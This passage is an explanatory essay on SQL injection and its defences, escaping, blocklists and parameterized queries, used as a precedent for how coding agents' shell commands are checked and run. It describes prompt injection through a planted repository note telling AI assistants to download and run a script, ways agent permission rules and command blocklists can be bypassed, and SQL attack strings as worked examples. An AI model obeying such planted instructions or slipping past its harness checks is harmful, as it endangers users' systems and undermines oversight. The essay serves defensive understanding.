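# Parameterized Queries and Escaping as a Precedent for Structured Command Execution by Coding Agents

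## What do a database query and a coding agent's shell command have in common?

SQL injection is an attack in which a database interprets supplied data as part of a query's code. Programmers have discussed it since the late 1990s, and the lasting defence has been the parameterized query, which contains placeholders and is sent separately from the values that fill them. Coding agents, which are language models equipped to work on software, raise a related problem. An agent mostly acts by writing a line of text and passing it to a shell, a program such as Bash that interprets the line as a small program and starts other programs from it. In both cases, one program composes a string of characters, and another has to determine what to do from those characters alone.

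### How a database reads a query

A relational database keeps its records in tables, and other programs ask for those records in a language called SQL. A shop's website that looks up a customer by surname might send this:

```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Smith'
```

The query selects every column (the asterisk) of each row in the table `customers` whose `name` is Smith. It reaches the database as plain text, so the database must first work out its structure. In PostgreSQL, an open-source database, a lexer picks out keywords such as `SELECT` and identifiers such as `customers`, and a parser then checks the syntax. According to PostgreSQL's *The Parser Stage*, the result is a parse tree if the string is valid and an error if it isn't. The tree for this query holds one table and one condition, which compares a column with a constant. Later stages work from the tree, so the parser's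 interpretation of the text determines what the query means.

Only the pair of single quotes marks Smith as data. A string constant, in PostgreSQL's definition, is any sequence of characters bounded by single quotes. Suppose the website builds its query by pasting. It holds the text up to and including the opening quote, adds whatever the visitor typed, and adds a closing quote. This works for Smith and for most other surnames, and then a customer called O'Brien comes along:

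```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'O'Brien'
```

The parser treats the apostrophe in `O'Brien` as the closing quote. The string constant becomes just `O`, `Brien` follows it where the grammar doesn't allow it, and the final quote opens a second string that never ends, so the database returns an error.

Nobody has attacked anything here. PHP Delusions' *The Hitchhiker's Guide to SQL Injection prevention*, a guide for web programmers, describes a similar case in which an honest student, Sarah O'Hara, cannot be added to a class because the apostrophe in her surname breaks the SQL statement. In SQL, two adjacent apostrophes inside a string, as in `'O''Brien'`, stand for one literal apostrophe. This is escaping, which means marking special characters in data so that an interpreter reads them literally. It proved an unreliable defence once people began supplying hostile text.

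O'Brien gets an error only because the text that spilled out of the quotes happens not to be valid SQL. A visitor can choose text that is. If someone types `' OR '1'='1` into the surname box, the same pasting produces this:

```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The parser accepts the query and builds a tree with two conditions joined by `OR`, the programmer's comparison and the one the visitor added. The second condition is always true, so the database returns every customer. *SQL Injections*, a university course text, covers two more tricks of this kind. A semicolon ends the statement so that a new one can follow, and a double dash turns the programmer's leftover characters into a comment. The text explains that the user's values "are actually parsing as part of the query", which accounts for both O'Brien's case and the attacker's.

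### How a shell reads a line

A shell also receives text and has to find the structure in it, but its language has more special characters than an SQL string does, and it can start nearly any program on the machine. GNU Project's *Shell Operation* sets out Bash's work in seven steps. The Open Group's *Shell Command Language* (2024), which is part of the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, gives nearly the same steps with far more detail. A harmless command is enough to follow them:

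```
grep -rn TODO src | wc -l
```

Programmers often leave themselves notes marked TODO, and this command counts the lines that contain one. `grep` prints the lines that match a pattern. The `-r` option makes it search `src` and everything below it, and `-n` adds line numbers. `wc -l` counts the lines it receives.

The shell first divides the line into words and operators. Unquoted spaces end words, and the vertical bar is an operator with or without spaces around it, so the result is four words, an operator and two more words. Quoting takes effect at this stage, so the shell keeps the quoted phrase "TODO later" as one word. Without the quotes, `grep` would search for `TODO` and treat `later` as the name of a file. The Open Group lists fifteen characters that a user must quote for the shell to treat them literally, including the space, the semicolon, the dollar sign and both quotation marks,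 and another fourteen that may need quoting depending on where they appear. O'Brien causes trouble here too, because the apostrophe in `grep -rn O'Brien src` opens a quoted string that is never closed. The shell then reports a syntax error or, in an interactive session, waits for more input.

Next, the shell parses the words and operators into commands. In the example it finds two simple commands joined by a pipe.

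The shell then performs expansion, replacing some of the words with other text. It replaces `$HOME` with the value of the variable HOME, `*.py` with the names of the files that match that pattern, and `$(date)` with the output of running the command `date`. The six words in the example contain nothing to expand, so they don't change.

The shell finds operators before it expands variables, so a semicolon stored in a variable does not end the command. The shell does split an unquoted variable's value at spaces and match file patterns in it, so one variable can become several arguments. If a program instead pastes the value into the command line before passing it to the shell, the shell treats an unquoted semicolon in that value as an operator. Putting double quotes around the pasted value does not make it safe, because the dollar sign stays special inside them under the Open Group's rules,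 and the shell still runs the command in a pasted `$(...)`.

The shell then sets up where input comes from and where output goes. The pipe in the example connects the output of `grep` to the input of `wc`. If the line ended in `> todo.txt`, a redirection, the shell would open that file and normally erase any existing contents. It would also leave the symbol and the file name out of the arguments it passes to `wc`. A shell line can therefore overwrite a file without naming any program whose job is to write files.

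Last, the shell starts the programs. It looks for each command name among its built-in commands and functions, then in a list of directories, and passes each program an argument list of separate strings. `grep` receives `grep`, `-rn`, `TODO` and `src`, and `wc` receives `wc` and `-l`. The shell has already acted on the spaces, the pipe and any quotation marks, so the programs don't receive them. `wc` prints a number, and the shell collects the exit status, a code that indicates success or failure.

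### How a command gets from a model to a shell

A language model produces text and cannot run anything itself. A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex, combines a model with a harness, the software that carries out the actions the model asks for. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the Codex harness as a loop that takes input from a user and has the model generate either a reply or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something specific, such as run a command. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the harness builds a prompt and sends it to the model. If the model responds with a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle may run dozens of times before the user gets a message, and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* allows for hundreds of tool calls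 in a single turn.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent how many TODO notes remain in a project. The model calls the harness's shell tool with the command `grep -rn TODO src | wc -l`. The call has separate fields for the tool's name and its inputs, but the command is a single string in one field. A website's finished database query is also a single string, however carefully the programmer organised the code that built it.

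Before running the string, the harness usually checks whether to run it immediately, refuse it, or wait for a person's approval. A person could hardly read hundreds of commands per request carefully. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a broad prohibition overrides a narrower permission. Claude Code enforces these rules rather than the model, so a prompt cannot grant a permission.

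Claude Code recognises seven separators between commands, including the pipe, and requires each part of a compound command to qualify on its own. The TODO command normally runs without approval because `grep` and `wc` both belong to a built-in set of read-only commands. If the command ended in `> todo.txt`, Claude Code would also check that file against its editing rules. When it cannot fully parse a command, it stops treating the command as read-only and asks the user. It always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters.

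All of this requires the checker to read the command roughly as a shell would, finding the separators, quotes and nested commands. Bash then parses the approved string again from the beginning. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) reports the same arrangement in eight production coding agents, including Codex and Google's Gemini CLI but not Claude Code. In each, a checker parses the string with its own parser, and the harness then passes the same raw string to a system shell. The paper is a single-author preprint, but its description of how the products work does not depend on its measurements. The approval is therefore based on the checker's reading of the command, while the effects depend on the shell's. The two readings should agree on a line as simple as the TODO search, but agreement is much harder to ensure across the whole shell language that the Open Group specifies, with its nested substitutions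 and several kinds of quoting.

Even a check that divides the line correctly still works on text. Anthropic warns that a rule matches the command as the model wrote it, so a rule against `git push`, which uploads changes to a shared repository, does not catch the equivalent `git -C . push`. For limits that must hold however the command is spelled, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a running program can read, write or reach. The University of Vermont makes the same distinction in its support pages on Claude Code, explaining that Claude Code evaluates permission rules before a tool runs, while the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox regardless of what the command does.

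A command can be harmful even when the user means well, because it may reflect someone else's wishes. Prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions in the text it reads as if they came from its user. The loop allows this because the harness appends each command's output to the prompt, so a file's contents reach the model in the same stream of text as the user's request. Suppose the agent runs only the `grep` half of the command, to read the notes themselves, and a stranger who once contributed to the project has left a note telling AI assistants to download and run a certain script. The model may well ignore the note. If it doesn't, it will write a correct shell command that downloads and runs the script, and the checker and the shell will both parse that command correctly. Li names repository files, build logs and issue trackers (where people report bugs) as untrusted text that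 can steer an agent's commands in this way.

This complicates the comparison with databases. O'Brien's name was one value in a query that a programmer had otherwise written in full, and a parameterized query sends that value separately from the query text. In an agent's command, the model writes everything from the program name to the last file name, and a stranger may have influenced any of it. But the shell has the same weakness databases had, because it takes code and data in one string and relies on punctuation to tell them apart. The question is whether separating code from data can protect these commands as it protected queries.

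## Why did escaping and blocklists fail to stop SQL injection?

Escaping and blocklists leave a query as one string and try to make it harmless before the database parses it. Programmers relied on them for years after SQL injection became known, and escaping works in the case most of them had in mind, a surname between quotation marks. It fails in less obvious cases because the escaping code has to parse the text exactly as the database does, and the two are separate programs.

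The first public description of the attack appeared in the hacker magazine *Phrack* on Christmas Day 1998. *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998) noted that Microsoft SQL Server 6.5 would run two statements sent as one string, so a visitor could append a query to the one a web page sent. According to the article, a colleague reported this to Microsoft, which replied that there was no problem. The article advises programmers to quote strings, double any single quotes inside them, and check that numbers contain only digits. Its last recommendation, which it considers the best, is to stop writing raw SQL in web pages and pass the visitor's values as parameters to stored procedures, which are queries kept in the database. Passing values as parameters became the lasting remedy.

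Much of the discussion over the next few years concerned filtering instead. In May 1999 Astley and Rain Forest Puppy, in *NT ODBC Remote Compromise*, warned that Jet, the engine behind Microsoft's Access databases, would run program code embedded in a string expression, so the quotation mark was not the only dangerous character. Aithal (1999) replied on the same mailing list with a longer escaping function that also handled the vertical bar but could not protect against special characters discovered later.

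### How doubling a quotation mark works

After an opening quote, the database's lexer collects characters until it reaches another quote, and then looks at the character after that. If it is also a quote, the lexer adds one apostrophe to the string and carries on. Otherwise the string ends there. An escaping function relies on this rule and doubles every apostrophe in a value. For the visitor who typed `' OR '1'='1` into the surname box, the result is:

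```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ''' OR ''1''=''1'
```

When every apostrophe in the visitor's input is doubled, the lexer reads each pair as one literal apostrophe, so only the programmer's closing quote ends the string. The database searches for a customer whose surname is the entire input and finds nobody. rain forest puppy (2000) accepted in *How I hacked PacketStorm* that doubling every quote in a string keeps all of it as data.

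Escaping reliably prevents SQL injection only if the value sits between quotes, the escaping function and the database treat the same bytes as apostrophes, nothing alters the text after escaping, and the programmer remembers to escape it.

### Values with no quotes around them

Escaping apostrophes by doubling them doesn't protect numeric fields, because SQL doesn't need quotes around numbers. In the late 1990s, Microsoft's web server supported query templates called IDC files, which doubled apostrophes automatically. rain.forest.puppy showed that this protected a telephone directory when visitors searched it by name but not when they searched it by number. A condition such as `phone=5551212` has no closing quote, so the database treated anything typed after the digits as more SQL, even if it contained no apostrophe for the template to double.

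The break-in at PacketStorm, a security website, worked the same way. Its discussion forum ran on a package called wwwthreads, and rain forest puppy downloaded an evaluation copy to read the source. The script that saved a user's profile passed twenty values through a quoting function. It pasted four others, all numbers, straight into the query. Guessing that the paid version had a similar gap, rain forest puppy submitted a 5 for the preferred sort order, followed by two more settings, the account's status and its security level. In simplified form, the database received this:

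```
UPDATE Users SET Sort=5, Status='Administrator', Security=100, Display='threaded' ...
```

The account became an administrator's, which put some 800 stored passwords within reach.

The advisory's remedy for numbers was a function that deletes everything except digits. Table names, which also appear without quotes, needed a different function. Programmers therefore had to choose a function based on where each value would go in the query, and many chose wrongly. PHP Delusions counts hundreds of answers on the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow that recommend escaping table and column names as if they were strings, which gives no protection.

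### Bytes that mean different things in different encodings

Even between quotes, escaping depends on how each program turns bytes into characters. GBK, an encoding for Chinese, uses one byte for an apostrophe and two for a Chinese character. PHP, a language for building websites, had a function called `addslashes()` that put a backslash before each apostrophe, another form of escaping that the MySQL database accepts. The function worked one byte at a time. Shiflett (2006), in *addslashes() Versus mysql_real_escape_string()*, showed what happens when a visitor sends the byte BF followed by an apostrophe, which is the byte 27:

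| Step | Bytes | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor's input | BF 27 | To `addslashes()`, an unimportant character and an apostrophe |
| After escaping | BF 5C 27 | To `addslashes()`, the same character, a backslash and a harmless apostrophe |
| In a GBK database | BF5C 27 | One Chinese character, then an apostrophe that ends the string |

The backslash added to escape a quote can become the second half of a Chinese character, which leaves the quote unescaped. Shiflett used this to log in to a test site without a valid username or password. The same problem affects any encoding in which a multibyte character can end in 5C, the backslash byte, but UTF-8 has no such characters.

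MySQL offered a better function, `mysql_real_escape_string()`, which takes the encoding into account. In February 2005, Winstead's *String escaped incorrectly with client character set 'gbk'* passed on a user's report that the function mishandled GBK, and MySQL closed the report in May 2006. In reply to Shiflett, ilia.ws' *mysql real escape string versus prepared statements* described another gap. A program can switch a connection to GBK by sending the database a query, and people without administrator access to a server commonly did so. By design, the database made the switch but the escaping function kept using the old encoding, so it behaved just like `addslashes()`.

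### Escaping lasts for one reading

The database removes escaping when it parses a query. When a website writes O'Brien as `'O''Brien'` in a query, the database correctly saves the name with one apostrophe. If the site later pastes the saved name into another query, the name needs escaping again.

Second-order injection exploits a programmer who forgets this. Anley (2002), in *Advanced SQL Injection In SQL Server Applications*, described a visitor who registers under the username `admin'--`. The site escapes the apostrophe correctly, and the database stores the name. When the visitor changes their password, the site checks the old one, fetches the username from the database and builds this:

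```
UPDATE users SET password = 'new' WHERE username = 'admin'--'
```

The apostrophe ends the string at `admin`, and the double dash turns the leftover quote into a comment, so the visitor has set the administrator's password. Anley thought most large applications that relied on escaping had this problem. The mistake is easy to make because the dangerous value comes from the site's own records, and the site escaped the visitor's original input correctly.

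Text can also change between escaping and parsing. In another of Anley's examples, a site escapes a username and then trims it to 16 characters. A visitor enters fifteen letters and an apostrophe. Escaping doubles the apostrophe, which makes 17 characters, and trimming removes the second apostrophe. The database reads the remaining apostrophe and the programmer's closing quote as an escaped apostrophe, so the string continues into the password field, where the visitor can place SQL.

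### The forgotten call

A large website may paste values into queries in hundreds of places, and an attacker needs only one where the escaping is wrong. If a programmer escapes correctly 99 times out of 100, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all of 200 places right is about 13%. PHP Delusions notes that nothing forces programmers to escape a value. Some skip it deliberately because they sort data into "clean" and "unclean" and escape only what they regard as user input.

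Such gaps still occur. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists one from 2025 in a donation plugin for WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. The plugin didn't sufficiently escape one parameter, a list of donation numbers, which let people with the lowest level of account extract data from the database after making a donation.

### Magic quotes

Programmers sometimes forgot to call the escaping function, so PHP tried making escaping automatic. Its magic quotes feature put a backslash before every quotation mark and backslash in the data a visitor submitted, before the programmer's code received it. The feature began as a convenience and later served to protect beginners. It was on by default in PHP 3 and 4.

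PHP's magic quotes escaped data too early, on arrival, before it was clear whether a value would end up in a query, an email or a web page. As a result, the surname O'Brien appeared as `O\'Brien` in emails and web pages. The feature did not protect numbers or values that a site reused from its own database, and because it worked like `addslashes()`, it shared the GBK flaw. Programmers also still had to think about escaping. According to a request in PHP's bug tracker to remove the feature, a function handling both form data and internal data had to account for whether magic quotes had already processed its input.

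Shiflett's *Magic Quotes* argued that sites were less secure with the feature on. When it is off, the first customer called O'Brien causes a database error, and the programmer learns that the query is open to injection. The feature prevents that error, so the programmer may never learn to escape data properly.

In their proposal to retire magic quotes, PHP's developers eventually agreed that the feature was "not the best solution to any problem". They deprecated it in version 5.3 and removed it in 5.4, according to the PHP Manual's *Magic Quotes*, which advises programmers to escape data when they need to.

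### PostgreSQL's escaping functions in 2025

Casual design may not fully explain PHP's troubles, because PostgreSQL, a more careful project, had a similar flaw much later. PostgreSQL's developers maintain both the database and libpq, a library that other programs use to communicate with it. In February 2025 they published *CVE-2025-1094* (2025), an advisory on four of libpq's escaping functions. These functions did not properly neutralise quoting syntax in text that failed encoding validation, meaning text with bytes that don't form valid characters. If an application used the escaped result to build input for psql, PostgreSQL's interactive terminal, an attacker who could supply such text could inject SQL.

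A related flaw affected PostgreSQL's command-line utilities when the client used BIG5, an encoding for traditional Chinese, and the server used one of two other encodings. The developers fixed both flaws in PostgreSQL 13 through 17 and rated the vulnerability's severity 8.1 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-1094* rated it Important because it also allowed arbitrary code execution through psql.

The flaw was narrow, since the advisory rates the attack as complex and most applications have no reason to pass untrusted text to psql. But it occurred even though the same developers wrote both the escaping functions and psql, and could have learned from nearly two decades of published encoding attacks.

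### Parser differentials

A parser differential occurs when two programs read the same text differently. The GBK attack is the clearest example, because `addslashes()` wrote three bytes as three characters and the database read them as two. The other failures of escaping involve a similar mismatch. Code that doubles apostrophes assumes the database will read a string, which is not true in a numeric field. Code that trims an escaped name changes the text the escaping was based on.

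An escaping function in effect reimplements part of the database's lexer, often written by other people. It has to handle the encoding, the special characters and the value's position in the query the same way the database does. It also has to match the database on malformed input, where two programs can easily differ because no correct reading exists. An attacker needs only one input that the two handle differently. Forgetting to call the function is a simpler mistake, but the database can't catch it either, because the unescaped value arrives as part of the same text as the programmer's SQL.

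The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for web developers, places escaping last of four defences and labels it "strongly discouraged". It calls escaping "frail compared to other defenses" and does not guarantee that it will prevent every injection. It recommends that new applications use parameterized queries, stored procedures or a library that builds the queries.

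### Blocklists of SQL words

A blocklist rejects any value that contains a forbidden pattern, rather than altering the value. Anley prints a sample function with seven patterns: `select`, `insert`, `update`, `delete`, `drop`, the double dash and the apostrophe. The function searches for them anywhere in the text, regardless of case.

The list rejects a lot of harmless text, such as the name O'Brien and a florist's order for snowdrops, which contains `drop`. It also lets attacks through. Entering `1 OR 1=1` in a customer number field matches none of the seven patterns, yet it makes the condition true for every row. Adding `or` to the list would block that input, but it would also block names like Victoria and Gordon.

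Anley objected that "known bad" input changes as people discover new attacks, so a blocklist is always out of date. Combining filters could make matters worse. If a site checks for forbidden words and then deletes apostrophes, a visitor can put an apostrophe inside a forbidden word to get it past the check, and the deletion restores the word. A blocklist's author has to anticipate every harmful input that the database would accept, which is at least as hard as knowing how the database interprets a quotation mark, as escaping requires.

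The usual alternative to a blocklist is an allowlist. MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, recommends accepting only input that strictly conforms to a specification. This works well for telephone numbers but less well for surnames, because the specification has to permit apostrophes. Anley preferred to ban apostrophes altogether, which protects the database but prevents people with names like O'Brien from entering them correctly.

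Blocklists of shell commands have a similar weakness. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) tested 1,709 blocklists written for AI agents and estimated that between 69.0% and 98.6% did not fully block the operations they were meant to prevent.

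## What does a prepared statement guarantee, and what does it leave open?

Parameterized queries need no escaping because the values never enter the query's text. A placeholder, such as `$1` in PostgreSQL or `?` in MySQL, marks each value's position. Databases support this with prepared statements, parsing the query with its placeholders before binding values to them.

### Parse, Bind, Execute

PostgreSQL accepts queries in two ways. In the simple query protocol, a program sends a finished string, which the server parses and runs at once. The extended query protocol, according to PostgreSQL's *Overview*, splits this work into parsing, binding and execution. Suppose the shop's website uses the extended protocol to look up a customer's number by surname:

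```
SELECT id FROM customers WHERE name = $1
```

The website first sends a Parse message containing exactly this text. The server parses it, finds the table and columns, and works out what type of data the placeholder needs. A prepared statement is the result of this work. Simplified, its parse tree looks like this:

```
SELECT statement
├── columns: id
├── table: customers
└── WHERE
    └── comparison (=)
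        ├── column: name
        └── value: $1
```

The surname hasn't reached the server yet. It arrives in a second message, Bind, which names the prepared statement and carries the values. Suppose the visitor typed the textbook attack, `' OR '1'='1`. Under the layout in PostgreSQL's *Message Formats*, these are the fields of the Bind message that deal with the value:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
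| Number of values | 1 |
| Length of the first value in bytes | 11 |
| First value | `' OR '1'='1` |

The server reads the length of the value, then reads that many bytes. It doesn't search for a closing quote, so an apostrophe is just another byte. Shiflett's GBK attack also fails because no combination of bytes can end the value early.

An Execute message then runs the statement. The server compares each customer's name with those eleven characters and finds nobody. If the website had pasted the same input between quotes, the parser would have built a different tree below `WHERE`:

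```
WHERE
└── OR
    ├── comparison (=)
    │   ├── column: name
    │   └── value: ''
    └── comparison (=)
        ├── value: '1'
        └── value: '1'
```

Binding also prevents injection through numeric values, which escaping did not. If the query ends in `WHERE id = $1` and the visitor submits `1 OR 1=1`, PostgreSQL tries to convert the whole input to an integer and returns an error.

According to PostgreSQL's *Message Flow*, Parse accepts only one statement, and a second causes a syntax error, because allowing several would complicate the protocol. This rule blocks the 1998 trick of appending a whole new query, even if a programmer has pasted a value into the query text, though it wasn't designed as a defence. In that case an attacker can still add a condition to the one statement allowed.

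Programmers rarely write these messages themselves. The libpq function `PQexecParams` takes the query text and the values as separate arguments, which PostgreSQL recommends to avoid "tedious and error-prone quoting and escaping".

A prepared statement guarantees that the database fixes the query's structure before any value arrives. That structure includes the kind of statement, its tables, columns, operators and function calls, and how they fit together. Each value can only fill the place its placeholder marks, as a single value of the expected type. PostgreSQL usually chooses the execution plan during Bind, so a value may affect how the server searches for rows, but it can't change the query's structure.

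A prepared statement's guarantee covers every possible parameter value, so nobody has to list the dangerous ones or know how the lexer treats them. But it holds only if the text in the Parse message contains nothing from an attacker, and it covers only that one parse.

### Two formal definitions of injection

Su and Wassermann gave the first formal definition of injection in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006), basing it on the parse tree. They treat a website as a function that builds a query from constant strings and user inputs, which it may filter first. A policy lists the grammatical forms an input may take, such as a string, a number or a column name.

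A query is then an attack if it meets two conditions:

- It has a valid parse tree.
- At least one input appears in it without being a valid syntactic form, meaning that no single node of a permitted kind has exactly that input beneath it.

The input `Smith` passes because one node, the text inside the string, covers exactly that input. The input `' OR '1'='1` fails because its first apostrophe closes one string and its last character belongs to another, so no node covers exactly what the visitor typed. The unescaped O'Brien query isn't an attack under this definition because it doesn't parse.

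Su and Wassermann implemented the definition in a checker, SQLCHECK, which marks where each input begins and ends and rejects any query whose inputs violate it. They tested it on five web applications, each in two programming languages. It stopped all 36,848 attacks and allowed all 7,648 legitimate requests, typically taking about three milliseconds per query. An independent group had assembled the attacks from published exploits, so, as Su and Wassermann acknowledge, none were designed to defeat SQLCHECK.

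Bound values can only take the position of literals such as strings and numbers, but SQLCHECK can also allow larger pieces of SQL. For example, the bug tracker Bugzilla lets people save search conditions and reuse them, which requires pasting a piece of SQL into a query. A SQLCHECK policy can permit a whole condition there, which a placeholder can't hold.

Six years later Ray and Ligatti, in *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012), argued that a change in the tree was the wrong test. Their definition depends on whether the input becomes code. They start from values, which are terms with nothing left to compute, such as `5`, `'Smith'` or `TRUE`. A closed value also contains no variables. A character in a query is code if it can't belong to any closed value:

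> Code(*p*, *i*) holds if, for every stretch of the program *p* that includes character *i*, the shortest term containing that stretch is not a closed value.

An injection occurs exactly when at least one character copied from an untrusted input is code. For the textbook attack the two definitions agree, since the input contributes the operators `OR` and `=`. Ray and Ligatti chose eleven examples to compare their definition with earlier ones, and it disagreed with SQLCHECK's on eight. Some of the cases are:

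| Query fragment | Input | Su and Wassermann | Ray and Ligatti |
|---|---|---|---|
| `password='' OR 1=1 --'` | `' OR 1=1 --` | Attack | Attack |
| `pin=exit()` | `exit()` | No attack | Attack |
| `password=password` | `password` | No attack | Attack |
| `filename='f.e'` | `f` and `e`, separately | Attack | No attack |

The function call `exit()` forms one complete node, so the older definition can accept it even though the database executes it. In the third row, the input is a column name, so the query compares the password column with itself, which is true for every record that has a password. In the last row, a user supplies a file name and an extension, and the program joins them with a dot inside one string. Neither input is a complete node, so SQLCHECK rejects a harmless query.

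The disagreement partly depends on the policy. Ray and Ligatti concede that SQLCHECK could forbid function calls, but they doubt that engineers would know exactly which forms to forbid. They also point out that no such policy can handle integers properly, because an integer is a value in a comparison but code in a column's type, as in `CHAR(40)`, and permitting integers permits both. Ray and Ligatti's test seems better for defining injection in general.

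Under both definitions, a bound value is not an injection, because it fills the position of one literal and is a closed value. Ray and Ligatti also proved that, in a simplified version of SQL, some input will inject code into any program that always copies an untrusted input unchanged into its query and produces a valid query for at least one non-empty input. Their proof shows how to construct such an input. For example, where a program expects the text `fname` inside a string, an attacker can submit `f' + GLOBAL + 'name`, which splits the string in two and adds a variable between the parts.

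Detecting injection exactly also provably requires watching the program as it runs and tracking which characters came from untrusted sources. Earlier systems that tracked data this finely could slow programs by thousands of percent. Binding the value makes this tracking unnecessary.

### Names and sort order

A placeholder stands for a value, so it can't stand for anything the database needs in order to build the tree. A query containing `FROM $1` is a syntax error in PostgreSQL, because the server can't look up a table's columns without the table's name. A placeholder in a column's position can be more confusing, since `SELECT $1 FROM customers` is valid. If the website binds `name`, the database returns the text "name" once for each customer instead of the customers' names.

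Sort order has the same problem. Many websites let visitors sort a list by clicking a column heading. `ORDER BY $1` sorts by a constant, so the rows come back in no particular order. The database also rejects a placeholder for `DESC`, the keyword that reverses the order.

The programmer therefore has to put these parts into the query text. The safe way is to use an allowlist inside the program. If the visitor asks for "newest", the program adds `ORDER BY created DESC`, which the programmer wrote. It refuses any request that isn't on the list, so the visitor's own text never enters the query. Programmers who instead paste in the visitor's column name, even with correct escaping, again rely on two programs parsing the same characters the same way.

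### Values that something interprets later

Some values contain a small language of their own. SQL's `LIKE` operator compares text with a pattern in which a percent sign matches any run of characters and an underscore matches any single one. Suppose a shop checks discount codes like this, because its programmer wanted to ignore differences in formatting:

```
SELECT discount FROM codes WHERE code LIKE $1
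```

A visitor who enters `%` matches every code in the table. The parse tree still holds one comparison with one value, so neither formal definition counts this as an injection. The visitor has used the pattern language as designed, but where the programmer expected plain text. The programmer can fix this by using `=` instead of a pattern match, or by escaping the percent signs, underscores and backslashes in the value. Escaping is needed because the pattern mixes ordinary characters with special ones, as a pasted query does. A mistake here usually exposes extra rows but doesn't let the visitor run new SQL. Command-line programs can also treat parts of their arguments as special, whether a shell or another program starts them.

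Stored procedures can do more damage, because they can turn a value back into query text. Suppose the website calls a procedure and correctly binds the surname as its argument, and the procedure, written in PostgreSQL's own procedural language, contains this line:

```
EXECUTE 'SELECT id FROM customers WHERE name = ''' || surname || '''' INTO found;
```

The double bars join strings, so the procedure pastes the surname between quotes and has the database parse the result as a new query. The input `' OR '1'='1` arrives safely through Bind and then becomes code in the second parse. Passing values to stored procedures was rain.forest.puppy's best advice in 1998, but it only works if the procedure keeps them separate too. This version does:

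```
EXECUTE 'SELECT id FROM customers WHERE name = $1' INTO found USING surname;
```

Anley's second-order attack still works if a site binds a username when storing it but pastes it into the text of a later query, so programmers also need to bind values from their own database.

### Client libraries that imitate preparation

A program can appear to use prepared statements even though the database never receives one. PHP programs commonly access databases through PDO, a library that provides the same functions for many kinds of database. The programmer calls `prepare` with a query template and `execute` with the values. But for MySQL, PDO emulates prepared statements by default. It escapes the values itself, inserts them into the template, and sends the database one finished string.

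PT SWARM's *Hack the Elephant One Bite at a Time*, from researchers at the security company Positive Technologies, shows the difference in MySQL's log. With the default setting, the server receives a single query:

```
Query      SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE id = '1'
```

With imitation turned off, the same PHP code produces two steps:

```
Prepare    SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE id = ?
Execute    SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE id = 1
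```

The log shows the second line with the value filled in, but PDO sent the value separately. PDO's drivers for PostgreSQL and Microsoft SQL Server use real prepared statements unless the programmer turns on emulation, and those for SQLite and Firebird always use them.

To imitate preparation, PDO has to find the placeholders, and a question mark inside a string or comment isn't one. PDO therefore contains its own SQL parser, which brings back the parser differential. hashkitten (2025), in *A Novel Technique for SQL Injection in PDO's Prepared Statements*, showed how to exploit it. The example is a site that lets visitors choose which column to display. The programmer pastes the column name between backticks, which MySQL uses to quote names, and correctly doubles any backtick inside it. The visitor also supplies a fruit's name, which the programmer binds. The attack begins with a strange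 column name, in which `\0` stands for a byte with the value zero:

```
SELECT `?#\0` FROM fruit WHERE name = ?
```

In MySQL, the first question mark is part of a name. PDO's parser has no rule for a quoted name containing a zero byte, so it skips the backtick and treats the question mark as a placeholder. It then treats `#` as the start of a comment and ignores the real placeholder. PDO therefore puts the fruit's name inside the column name. It escapes the value as a string, which leaves backticks unchanged, so a backtick in the value ends the column name and everything after it is SQL. hashkitten used this to list the tables in the database.

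That version of the attack works on PHP 8.4. Earlier versions didn't require the zero byte, because PDO's parser didn't recognise backticks. hashkitten found that the attack can be stopped either by turning off PDO's imitation of prepared statements or by escaping the fruit's name by hand. The imitation had therefore made the query less safe than ordinary escaping would have. A template containing no text from visitors was safe with imitation on or off.

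Real preparation doesn't help if the client library damages the query first. PDO's Firebird driver always asks the database to prepare the statement, but it used to split the text into pieces and rebuild it beforehand. The function that copied the pieces stopped at the first zero byte. PT SWARM gives the example of a site that escapes two values with PDO's own function and pastes them into a query. If the first value is a zero byte and the second is ` OR 1=1 --`, the programmer's query is this:

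```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '\0' AND department = ' OR 1=1 --'
```

The driver dropped the zero byte and the quote after it, so Firebird received this:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = ' AND department = ' OR 1=1 --'
```

The first string now extends to the second value's opening quote, so the second value is parsed as SQL. PHP's maintainers fixed the flaw in May 2026. Zend's *Invalid NULL byte handling in Firebird prepared queries* (2026) lists affected releases in every PHP series from 8.1 to 8.5. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-14179* confirms that an attack requires values that the program has quoted and embedded in the statement. Values bound to placeholders in a fixed template don't meet that condition.

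### Structure and permission

A fixed structure keeps a query as the programmer wrote it, but somebody still has to decide whether it should run. Suppose the shop lets customers close their accounts:

```
DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = $1
```

Suppose a website takes a customer's number from a form and binds it to a query that deletes that customer's account. Customer 4127 changes the number to 4128 and deletes someone else's account. Binding does not prevent this, and it is not injection, because the database parsed the intended query and received one integer. Su and Wassermann assume that the constant parts of a query express what the programmer wants, so a query that drops a needed table by mistake is not an attack under their definition. Ray and Ligatti's definition does not depend on intentions. It counts typing SQL into phpMyAdmin, a tool for managing MySQL databases, as injection,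 even though the tool is meant for that.

Databases handle permission separately, through privileges granted to accounts. An administrator might give the website's account these:

```
GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE ON customers TO shop;
```

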